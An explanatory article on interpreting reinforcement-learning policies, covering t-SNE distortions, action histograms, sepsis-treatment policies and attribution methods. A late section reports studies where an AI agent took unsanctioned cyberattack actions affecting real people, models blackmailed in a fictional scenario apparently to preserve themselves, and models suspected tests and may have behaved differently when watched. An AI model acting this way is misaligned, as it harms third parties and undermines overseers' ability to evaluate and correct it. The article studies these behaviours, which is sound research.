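Take two large clusters. Any two points in the same cluster are 1 apart, and any two points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Now add 99 to every squared distance. In the formula for p(j|i), each term changes as follows:

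exp(−(d² + 99) / 2σ²) = exp(−99 / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−99 / 2σ²) is the same for every candidate neighbour, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. The probability of picking the closer neighbour is still 98.2%. The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so t-SNE also finds the same widths, and the input to the drawing stage is unchanged.

| | Original data | After adding 99 |
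|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 100 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 108 |
| Ratio of the distances | 3 | 1.04 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| t-SNE plot | two clusters | the same two clusters |

The silhouette score is a standard measure of how well clusters separate. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points, and it runs from −1 to 1. Bergam and colleagues prove that a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any positive score, however small. They also built an "impostor" version of a real dataset of measurements from 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

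Ordinary noise has much the same effect as adding a constant. If each state's embedding contains many numbers that vary at random, they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE's insensitivity to this added amount is useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because it lets the method find real clusters despite the noise. But the plot can mislead people who take the gaps between clusters as a measure of how much the states differ. In the altered data, a state differs almost as much from members of its own cluster as from members of the other, and the plot doesn't show this.

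Conversely, nearly identical data can give completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew very different plots, and they proved that changes this small are enough to produce any plot t-SNE can produce. They chose the changes deliberately, but data with many independent dimensions tends to have nearly equal distances between points. De Bodt and colleagues point out that real data often varies along far fewer dimensions than it has measurements, so the worst cases may be uncommon.

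Adding even one point to the data can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, the added point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the clusters are not too far apart, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. In hospital data, a patient might have a similar effect if software had filled in their missing measurements with averages.

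Switching methods helps only partly. In the same paper's tests, UMAP also produced almost the same clusters for the impostor data, although adding a single point disrupted its plot less. If PCA is run first, as Zahavy and colleagues did, adding a constant no longer leaves the plot exactly unchanged. But even then, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar plots and very different cluster strengths.

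### Outliers that the map cannot show

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the width of those points, or by 1 if the width is smaller than 1. They prove that for large datasets, no finished t-SNE plot can show a value much above 3.3, even if the value in the original data is 1,000. In their experiments the plotted value was rarely above 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

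This follows from a deliberate choice by van der Maaten and Hinton. In an earlier version of the formula, an outlier had almost no probability of being another point's neighbour, so it could be placed anywhere on the map without affecting the result. Their definition of p_ij guarantees every point at least 1/(2n) of the total probability, however remote it is. This gives the outlier a definite position, but t-SNE then has to place it near some other point.

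Bergam and colleagues used PCA and t-SNE to map 5,050 credit-card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

For a sepsis policy, the outliers may be patients unlike almost anyone in the training records. The policy had few similar cases to learn from, so its recommendations for these patients may be dangerous. If the map puts such a patient inside a large cluster, a reviewer will naturally assume that the policy treats that patient like the others. Clicking on points is unlikely to correct the mistake. If 50 of 5,050 states are unusual, a reviewer who checks 50 points at random has about a 60% chance of missing all the unusual ones.

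A list is better than a map for finding unusual states. Researchers can calculate how far each state is from its nearest neighbours in the original embedding space and read the states with the largest distances first. They should also do this for the raw measurements, because the network may represent an unusual patient as an ordinary one, and then even a perfect map of the embeddings wouldn't show that the patient is unusual.

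### When clusters do survive

Some theorems also support t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the early exaggeration phase pulls the points of a well-separated cluster together. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that the clusters stay apart from one another as well.

One theorem gives conditions under which t-SNE will very probably draw a map on which each point is at least twice as close to every member of its own cluster as to any point outside it. The dataset must be large enough, and no cluster may be very small. The two main conditions limit the squared distances between points in the original data, using a number γ greater than zero. First, each cluster must have a typical squared distance b. No two points in the cluster may be closer than b/(1 + γ) in squared distance,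 and each point must have at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b. Second, points in different clusters must be separated by a squared distance of at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b, where n is the number of points in the dataset.

For the two clusters from the table, with 1,000 points and γ = 0.01, the required ratio is 1 + 0.01 × 6.9, or about 1.07. The altered data has a ratio of 108/100 = 1.08, so it passes. The theorem and the criticism are therefore compatible. t-SNE can find a group whose members are consistently even slightly closer to one another than to other points, and it will then draw a wide gap around that group.

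The theorem guarantees that clear clusters in the data will appear on the map, but not that clusters on a map exist in the data. Researchers' data also may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bergam and colleagues describe 2021 work by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show and that did not satisfy those conditions.

The favourable proofs cover the map at the end of early exaggeration, and they assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas the usual setting is 12. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) instead studies the map with the lowest possible KL divergence, which is the map t-SNE is meant to find. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, this map squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny area. Zooming in doesn't help, because most points then have a close neighbour on the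 map that was far away in the data.

They also removed a band around the sphere's equator, which left two separate caps. In their numerical examples, t-SNE mostly separated the caps but lost the local structure inside each one. So a map may separate clusters correctly but misplace points within them, which matters to anyone who clicks on a patient and assumes that the surrounding points are similar patients.

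### How to check a map

De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 specialists, defend these maps as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test separately. In their own work, maps have drawn attention to unexpected groups of retracted papers and to duplicated samples. For a policy, the hypothesis is usually that the network has sorted states into groups that it handles differently. Suppose the clusters in a map of a sepsis policy's embeddings match the doses the policy chooses. The following checks would show how much we can conclude from that match.

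1. Calculate a cluster score in the original space, with the policy's chosen doses as the labels. The silhouette score is suitable because it falls when the real separation is weak. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose another score, which they call precision. For each state, it is the share of the neighbour weights that go to states with the same label. Precision helps to explain why expected clusters are missing from a map, because a low value means that t-SNE had no such structure to draw. But for t-SNE the weights are the probabilities p_ij, which stay the same when every squared distance rises by 99, so precision cannot reveal an exaggerated gap.

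2. Shuffle the labels and calculate the score again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real score beats all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, even for a score as low as 0.04. Consecutive states of one patient resemble each other and tend to get similar doses, so researchers should swap whole sequences of doses between patients with stays of similar length. Shuffling single steps makes the test too easy. Zahavy and colleagues compared their Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman groups with 10,000 random groupings and none did better, but random groupings also split up nearly identical consecutive screens, so this was probably a low bar.

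3. Run t-SNE again from other random starting positions and with other perplexities, such as 5, 30 and 50. Clusters that come and go are artefacts of the drawing. Then retrain the policy itself and repeat the analysis, since a stable map of one network may still describe an accident of its training. Neither kind of repetition protects against exaggerated gaps, which would be there every time.

4. Feed the same states through an untrained network, with the same design but random weights. If its embeddings cluster by dose just as well, the clusters come from the inputs and training had little to do with them. This is a real possibility, since the inputs often include the previous dose. *Policy Distillation* (2015) makes a similar point about a network that plays ten Atari games. Its first layer separated the games clearly, but the explanation may simply be that the games look different.

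5. Colour the same map by severity, for example by SOFA score, and by the time since admission. Colour it separately for fluids and for vasopressors too. If the clusters match severity better than dose, the simplest explanation is that the network has learned who is very ill.

6. Use the embeddings to predict the policy's doses for patients who played no part in the analysis. A simple method is to let the nearest states of other patients vote. This has to happen in the original space, because t-SNE only gives positions to the points it was run on and has no rule for placing a new one. The result needs a comparison, such as a prediction from the SOFA score and the last dose alone. If the embeddings do no better than that, the clusters have added nothing.

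Even a map that passes all six checks shows only what the network represents. Finding out whether the policy uses that information requires an intervention.

The quickest of these checks take minutes once the embeddings exist. Skipping them is harder to excuse in medicine than in Atari, where researchers can independently check the map against the game screens.

### Embeddings in which distance has a meaning

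The network in a typical policy has no reason to make distance meaningful. It learns whatever numbers help it choose actions, and two states could be far apart because of a difference that never affects a dose. Some researchers therefore train embeddings whose distances have a definition in terms of behaviour. The best-known definition is the bisimulation metric:

d(s,t) = max_a [ |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) ]

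Two states s and t are close if every action brings similar rewards and leads to similar next states. γ is again the discount factor, and P(·|s,a) gives the probability of each next state. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one set of probabilities into the other. W measures that distance using d itself, so the definition is circular, but starting from d = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a single answer when γ is below 1. The best achievable total rewards from s and t differ by at most d(s,t).

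For example, suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the outcome follows immediately after one decision. Without fluids, two patients both have a 60% chance of survival. With fluids, the first has a 90% chance and the second 70%. The patients are identical under one action and differ by 0.2 under the other, so with γ close to 1 the distance between them is about 0.2, regardless of how similar their blood pressures are. A network can then learn embeddings of the states whose distances match d.

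The survival chances are hard to estimate. The formula requires them for both patients under every action, including actions that clinicians almost never take in such cases. Hospital records can't supply these chances directly, and severity of illness distorts the evidence they do provide. The accuracy of a learned distance therefore depends on the accuracy of the survival predictions used to calculate it.

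Bisimulation also compares the consequences of actions and ignores the policy's choices. Two patients with identical prospects have a distance of zero even if the policy gives one a large dose and the other nothing. That difference in treatment may be what matters most for interpreting the policy. A variant replaces the difference in rewards with the difference in the policy's action probabilities and follows the states the policy would visit. This is closer to what people usually mean by similar behaviour, but it still requires predicting what happens next.

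Similar ideas exist for actions. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019) developed Act2Vec in *The Natural Language of Actions*, which places actions close together if they occur in similar contexts, as language software does with words. From 70,000 human drawings of squares, it learned an arrangement of pen strokes that reflected their directions and whether people drew the square clockwise. They prove that if several actions have almost the same statistical link with the next state, to within ε, then treating them as one action changes the expected total reward by at most

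6γε / (1 − γ)⁴

For γ = 0.99, this is about 594 million times ε, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if ε is extraordinarily small. It applies to embeddings based on the next state. These are hard to train, so the experiments instead used embeddings based only on neighbouring actions.

Hu and Montana (2019) reach a more usable bound in *Skill Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning under Morphological Heterogeneity*. They trained a shared embedding for robots with different bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, so that one could learn from the other. If the robots' embeddings differ by a KL divergence of at most δ, their expected rewards per step differ by at most

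m + ((b − a) / 2) √(2δ)

where rewards lie between a and b, and m is the largest difference between the two robots' reward functions. With rewards from 0 to 1, m = 0 and δ = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1. The proof assumes that every combination of state and action has its own unique place in the shared embedding. That fits awkwardly with the purpose of the embedding, which is to leave out whatever is specific to one robot.

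Plotting any of these embeddings with t-SNE would lose much of what the training achieved, because the guarantees apply to the numerical distances and t-SNE preserves little more than which points are near each other. To compare two patients under such a metric, a clinician would do better to look up the distance between them than to judge it from a map.

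## What does the distribution of actions in each state show?

A map of embeddings shows how a network represents states, but not what the policy does in them. Researchers can learn more about the policy's behaviour by feeding it recorded states and counting the actions it chooses. These counts can mislead because they combine results from states that may differ and leave out states that nobody recorded.

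### From one histogram to the full policy

An overall action histogram gives the share of all decisions that go to each action. For the usual sepsis policy it has 25 bars, which add up to 100%. Researchers can also calculate the distribution within a group of states, G, such as all patients with a SOFA score of 8 or more:

π(a|G) = average of π(a|s) over the states s in G

The full policy, π(a|s), has a separate distribution for every state.

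Suppose 100 patients are mildly ill, 100 are severely ill, and the only decision is whether to give a vasopressor. Two policies treat them as follows:

| | Mild patients treated | Severe patients treated | All patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Policy B | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The two policies have identical overall histograms, but splitting the patients by severity shows the difference. Policy A looks like ordinary medical practice, while policy B withholds the drug from most of the patients who are likely to need it.

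If Policy A treats 80 of 100 severely ill patients, it might give each of them an 80% chance of treatment, or it might always treat those 80 and never treat the other 20. Only the probabilities for individual patients can distinguish these cases. If the policy never treats 20 particular patients, a clinician will want to know what they have in common.

### Entropy, KL divergence and agreement

Reading 25 probabilities for each of thousands of states is impractical, so researchers condense each distribution into a single number, such as its entropy, H(π(·|s)). Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's action is in that state. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and reaches its maximum of 3.22 in natural logarithms, or 4.64 bits, when all 25 actions are equally likely.

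Kalra and colleagues define a policy's confidence as 1 minus its entropy, with entropy rescaled so that its maximum is 1. They tracked confidence while their agent learned Cartpole. It dropped from about episode 650, just as the policy began to change sharply between updates, and the signals that guide the network's learning almost vanished soon afterwards. A sudden change in entropy can therefore help locate a fault in training.

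The level of confidence is harder to interpret. Many agents don't produce action probabilities, because they estimate Q(s,a) for each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Kalra and colleagues convert these estimates into probabilities in proportion to e^Q. Two actions with estimates of 1.0 and 1.1 then get probabilities of 47.5% and 52.5%. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the estimates become 10 and 11, and the probabilities become 26.9% and 73.1%. The agent looks more confident even though it makes the same choices.

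Entropy also ignores which actions are likely. If every patient in a group has the same chance of treatment, policies A and B both have an entropy of 0.72 bits in both groups. KL divergence does distinguish them. Researchers calculate KL(π_b‖π), which compares the behaviour policy π_b with the learned policy π in each state. If the clinicians follow policy A, policy A has a divergence of 0 and policy B has a divergence of 1.2 bits in each group. The divergence is infinite if the learned policy never takes an action that clinicians sometimes take. Kalra and colleagues compare successive versions of a policy using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 1 bit (ln 2 nats).

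The agreement rate is the share of decisions on which the policy picks the recorded action. It is the easiest of these measures to explain, but even a perfect copy of the clinicians may not reach 100%. If the clinicians and the policy each independently treat a severely ill patient with probability 80%, they make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The rate also counts all disagreements equally. Giving fluid level 3 instead of 2 lowers it as much as giving level 4 instead of none.

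*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* shows how these measures can conflict. The paper compares IQL, a standard method for learning from fixed records, with Geo-IQL, which adds a penalty for combinations of state and action that are far from any in the records. On sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the results were:

| | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
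| KL divergence from clinicians | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.69 |

IQL is closer to the clinicians by overall agreement, and Geo-IQL is slightly closer by KL divergence. The divergences are surprisingly small. Each state includes dozens of measurements, so hardly any state occurs twice, and the records contain about one decision per state. If the calculation had treated that decision as the clinicians' whole distribution, the divergence in each state would be −ln π(a|s). The policies gave the clinicians' actions an average probability of about 0.57, which implies an average divergence of at least 0.55. The published figures are a hundred times smaller, so the clinicians' distribution must come from many states combined, and the paper's definition doesn't specify how. Combining states can hide large differences between policies. For example, the divergence between policies A and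 B is zero over all 200 patients.

### When the average is an action nobody would take

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, add another difficulty because the average action may be one that no driver took. Suppose that, in a set of recordings, half the drivers steered 30 degrees left to avoid a fallen tree and half steered 30 degrees right. The average angle is zero, which means driving straight into the tree. A histogram would show two peaks with nothing between them, but a single bell curve fitted to the same data would peak at zero.

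The same thing can happen inside a policy. A network that outputs a single number and learns by minimising squared error will learn the average of the recorded actions. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) trains policies to choose hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. Part of the training objective penalises the squared distance from the clinicians' doses. If half the clinicians would give a patient only an opioid and half only propofol, this penalty pulls the policy towards half a dose of each, which none of them chose. The other part of the objective rewards doses with a high predicted value and may pull the policy away from the average. Comparing histograms of recommended and recorded doses for similar patients would help to show which part had more influence.

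### Dose heat maps and the choice of groups

When a policy chooses doses of two drugs, researchers often draw the distribution as a heat map. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained a sepsis policy on 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They based the reward on discharge summaries, from which a language model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. To show what the policy does, they drew five-by-five grids of fluid and vasopressor levels and coloured each cell by its share of decisions. They made separate grids for patients with baseline SOFA scores below 8 and for those at 8 or above.

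The clinicians mostly chose low doses in both groups. The policy mostly recommended minimal treatment for the milder group, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors for the sicker group. A clinician can read such a grid and object to a particular cell without knowing anything about the network, and Policy B's mistake would be obvious in it.

Rare treatments are less visible. Tan and colleagues printed numbers only in cells with at least 4% of the decisions, the share each would have if all 25 treatments were equally common. A policy that gave the maximum of both drugs to 1% of patients would appear only as a faint tint. Patients are also grouped by their baseline score, so a patient who starts at 6 and worsens to 14 stays in the milder group.

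Grouping patients too broadly can hide a serious fault in a policy. Gottesman and colleagues found policies that recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, but the sicker group in these heat maps covers every score from 8 to 24. If 5% of the group's decisions concern patients with scores above 15, a policy that never treats these patients would raise the no-treatment cell by at most five percentage points, which a reader could easily overlook. Tan and colleagues examined patients above 15 separately when they studied the reward, and found that it favoured moderate treatment over minimal treatment. That is reassuring about the reward, but heat maps for the same patients would be better evidence about the policy.

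Very fine groups have too few patients to show the distribution of actions reliably. Splitting 25,370 stays by SOFA score (25 possible values), age (five bands) and ventilator use (yes or no) gives 250 groups with an average of about 100 stays, or four for each cell of the heat map. The extreme groups would have far fewer. In a group of 20 patients, a treatment that clinicians use 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing.

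This shortage affects the clinicians' side of the comparison more than the policy's. Clinicians' probabilities have to come from counts of real decisions, whereas a computer can calculate the policy's choice for a single patient, however unusual. Researchers can therefore check whether a group hides differences in the policy's behaviour by calculating

H(π(·|G)) − average of H(π(·|s)) over the states s in G

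The result is the mutual information between state and action within the group. It is zero if the policy's action probabilities are the same for every member. For policy A, it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits across all 200 patients, so the group needs splitting. A reasonable procedure is to start with groups that clinicians consider different, split those with a high value, and print the number of patients beside every grid.

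### Why agreement is not correctness

Romero-Hernández and Camara used 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies. One aimed only to reduce reported pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. They measured agreement for each stay as

C = 1 − (1/4T) Σ_k Σ_t |a_t,k − π_t,k| / max_k

Here T is the length of the stay in hours, a_t,k is the clinician's dose of drug k at hour t, π_t,k is the policy's dose, and max_k is the largest recorded dose of that drug. Both policies had high average agreement on patients outside the training data.

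They then calculated rank correlations between agreement and patient outcomes. Higher agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. However, higher agreement with the pain-only policy was also associated with slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.119), while higher agreement with the joint policy was associated with fewer (−0.316). Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference to patients with many other illnesses, for whom the policies disagreed in a way that average agreement had concealed. As the burden of illness rose, the pain-only policy increasingly favoured opioids and restricted propofol, while the joint policy did the opposite.

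High scores are also easy to get on this scale. If a patient receives 5% of the maximum dose of one drug and none of the other three, a policy that never prescribes anything scores 1 − 0.05/4, or about 99%.

The correlations with mortality look more informative, but confounding can reverse them. Suppose clinicians treat the 200 patients from the earlier example as policy A does. Treatment reduces the death rate of severely ill patients from 60% to 40%, and 5% of mildly ill patients die either way. Now consider a policy that never treats anyone:

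| | Mild | Severe | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians agreed with the policy (no treatment) | 80 | 20 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Clinicians disagreed with it (treatment) | 20 | 80 | 1 + 32 = 33 |

Mortality is half as high when the actions taken agree with the policy, even though following the policy would have caused 16 more deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and describe their results as associations.

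Tan and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at baseline. After adjustment, each standard deviation of extra distance between the clinicians' doses and the policy's was associated with about 62% higher odds of death and 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week. The adjustment cannot account for patients who got worse after baseline, or for signs of illness missing from the records. Tan and colleagues also found that clinicians gave higher doses when they departed from the policy, which they interpreted as a sign that the policy gets good results with less treatment. Some of that link is arithmetic, because a patient on high doses will be far from a policy that tends to recommend low ones. They compared their policy with a random one, whose associations with outcomes were weak or inconsistent. A policy of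 never treating would have been a harder comparison, because patients on high doses would also be far from it.

Geo-IQL's higher agreement in the last few steps is similarly ambiguous. If the patient recovered, the policy may have learned how to prepare someone for discharge. If the patient died, it repeated the last treatments before death, which may have been the best available or mistakes.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a policy is bad either, because a policy can't improve on clinicians without sometimes disagreeing with them. Agreement may be most useful for finding the cases where it is lowest, so that clinicians can read them. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe one such case, a patient with a very high burden of other illnesses, for whom the joint policy recommended lower opioid doses than the clinicians gave. The policy's recommendation matches guidelines for fragile patients.

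### States outside the records

All the hospital statistics so far describe the policy's choices in states that clinicians' patients reached. A policy that gives less fluid would, over a day or two, produce patients in different conditions, and the heat map doesn't cover its choices for them. (Researchers can list every state of a small simulated benchmark, such as the one Gross used.)

Knowing exactly how a policy acts in familiar states may not help predict how it acts in new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains a well-known example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the goal is to get past obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the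 end" require the same actions in every training level, so no histogram, entropy or agreement rate from those levels could have shown which rule the agent had learned.

Actions unlike those in the records are even riskier in offline learning, because the agent cannot test them. It may overrate an untried action and come to prefer it because no recorded outcome corrects the estimate. Geo-IQL is meant to prevent this by lowering the reward for each combination of state and action that is far, on average, from its ten nearest neighbours in the records. Readers of a heat map could use the same distance to see which recommendations are supported by similar recorded cases.

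### Resampling a language-model agent

A language-model agent, such as a chatbot that can also run programs, has a policy too. Its state is its context, x, which contains the task and everything the agent has written, done and observed so far. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes a turn in which the agent generates some reasoning, r, and then an action that depends on both x and r. The probability of an action is therefore an average over all the reasoning the agent might have produced:

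π(a|x) = Σ_r π(r|x) π(a|x,r)

This has the same form as a policy made of skills, with the reasoning in place of the hidden variable z. There are far too many possible reasoning texts to list, but researchers can restart the agent from the same context many times and count how often it takes each action.

A single run is weak evidence of how often a model takes an action. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent repeats of one task, someone who watched only one had a 79% chance of seeing no such action. Even with 43 runs, the true rate is uncertain, somewhere between about 11%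 and 35%. An action that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear in 100.

Resampling can also show which parts of the reasoning matter. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail. At each sentence they deleted the rest and let the model continue 100 times, then sorted the endings into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. The importance of a sentence S is the KL divergence between two distributions of endings:

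importance(S) = KL( p(ending | S replaced by a different idea) ‖ p(ending | S kept) )

Models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured each sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returned. By this stricter measure, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A reader who saw only one of these texts could easily have taken the remark about survival for the motive. The experiment doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation that affects the choice without appearing in the text.

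Some influences on a model's reasoning can be seen only in the distribution of its answers. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each question they picked a reasoning text that never mentioned the hint. They then put the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump, because the hint had biased many small steps.

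*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that for some prompts the model's behaviour is effectively settled before its reasoning starts, while for others it is settled during the reasoning. Finding out when this happens takes many runs. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence of a 50-sentence text, for example, takes 5,000.

These experiments suggest that the prompt alone is a poor description of an agent's state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, in 396 pairs where the original actions differed, and then forced the model to choose an action immediately. The model gave the action matching the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the action matching the prompt only 13% to 17%. Macar and colleagues, however, found that inserting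 a single handwritten sentence usually had little effect on blackmail. The results are probably compatible, because a model can ignore or correct one odd sentence only if it keeps reasoning before it acts.

### When the agent suspects a test

Resampling gives the distribution of actions in the contexts researchers supply, which are often artificial. The Mythos 5 incident resembles CoinRun in this respect. In a fully simulated network, an agent that attacks anything useful behaves the same as one that attacks only simulated targets. The difference between them became important when internet access let the agent reach real people.

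In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. A mistaken belief may not fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

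Models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI examined a pre-release version of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Suppose 1,000 test runs contain no harmful action. If suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, the true rate of harmful action is very probably below 0.3%. But if the model behaves better when suspicious, only the about 40 runs without suspicion are informative about ordinary use, where the rate could be as high as 7%.

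A model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as usual, so 7% is a pessimistic bound. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, this figure does not show how much behaviour changed or in which direction. To measure this change, researchers would need to resample from matched contexts in which the model does and does not suspect a test, and compare the distributions of actions.

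## Can a ranking of inputs or a simpler copy explain a policy?

Counts of actions show what a policy does in each kind of state, but not which inputs led it to do so. Attribution methods address this by scoring how much each input contributed to a choice. Another approach is to train a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to copy the policy, and then read the surrogate instead. Both can suggest good hypotheses, but an attribution can credit an input that the policy never uses, and a surrogate can match the policy on familiar states and then differ from it on new ones.

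### Scoring the inputs

When the input is an image, attribution produces a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest areas matter most to the choice. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) compares three ways of making one. Jacobian saliency calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Perturbation saliency blurs a small region and measures the effect on the policy. Object saliency covers a whole object, such as an enemy, and measures the effect on Q(s,a).

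Permutation importance is a common method for policies whose input is a list of measurements. Researchers shuffle the values of one input, such as lactate, among the patients and count how often the policy's choice changes. An input that the policy ignores scores zero. The score is an average over all patients, so it doesn't explain any particular decision.

Shapley values do explain single decisions. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the n inputs, and v(C) is the policy's output when it has only the inputs in the set C. The credit for input i is

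φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. In other words, reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much the output changes when input i appears, and average this change over every possible order.

Suppose a policy uses blood pressure and lactate to decide whether to give a vasopressor. For one patient, the probability of treatment is 30% with neither input, 60% with blood pressure alone, 40% with lactate alone and 90% with both. Blood pressure adds 30 percentage points if it is added first and 50 if it is added after lactate, so its credit is the average, 40. Lactate adds 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its credit is 20. The credits add up to 60 points, the difference between 30% and 90%. With 47 inputs there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ sets of inputs,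 so software estimates the credits from a sample of them.

### Filling in the missing inputs

A trained network can't run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute another value. How it picks that value can change the ranking.

Suppose a policy gives a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is low and ignores lactate completely. Half the patients have low blood pressure, half have high lactate, and 90% of those with high lactate also have low blood pressure. For a patient with both signs, the software could draw the missing value from all patients, or only from patients who match on the input it does have:

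| Source of the missing value | v(neither) | v(pressure) | v(lactate) | v(both) | Credit for pressure | Credit for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Matching patients | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With matching patients, lactate gets 40% of the credit for a decision it did not affect, because high lactate strongly suggests low blood pressure.

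Drawing from all patients gives the right answer here, but it can create impossible patients. Intensive-care records often include both the systolic blood pressure, which is the peak in each heartbeat, and the mean, which can't be higher than the peak. Shuffling the mean across patients will produce some with a peak of 80 and a mean of 95. The network was never trained on such patients, so its output for them is arbitrary but still counts towards the scores.

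Even a sensible policy can get misleading scores this way. Suppose two measurements are both low in half of patients and both normal in the other half, and a policy treats anyone with at least one low value. It treats 50% of real patients. If the software fills in the two values separately, only 25% of the resulting patients have two normal values, so v(neither) is 75%. Every credit is then measured relative to that 75%, a treatment rate the policy would never have in practice.

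*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a method for explaining game-playing policies, draws from matching states because unrealistic ones can make attributions unreliable. This is reasonable for asking what information a decision reflects. Drawing from all states is better for asking which inputs the network actually uses, provided that the results don't depend on impossible combinations. A ranking is hard to interpret if the researchers don't report which sampling method they used.

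### Do saliency maps survive a change in the game?

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test. For example, one claim was that an agent notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

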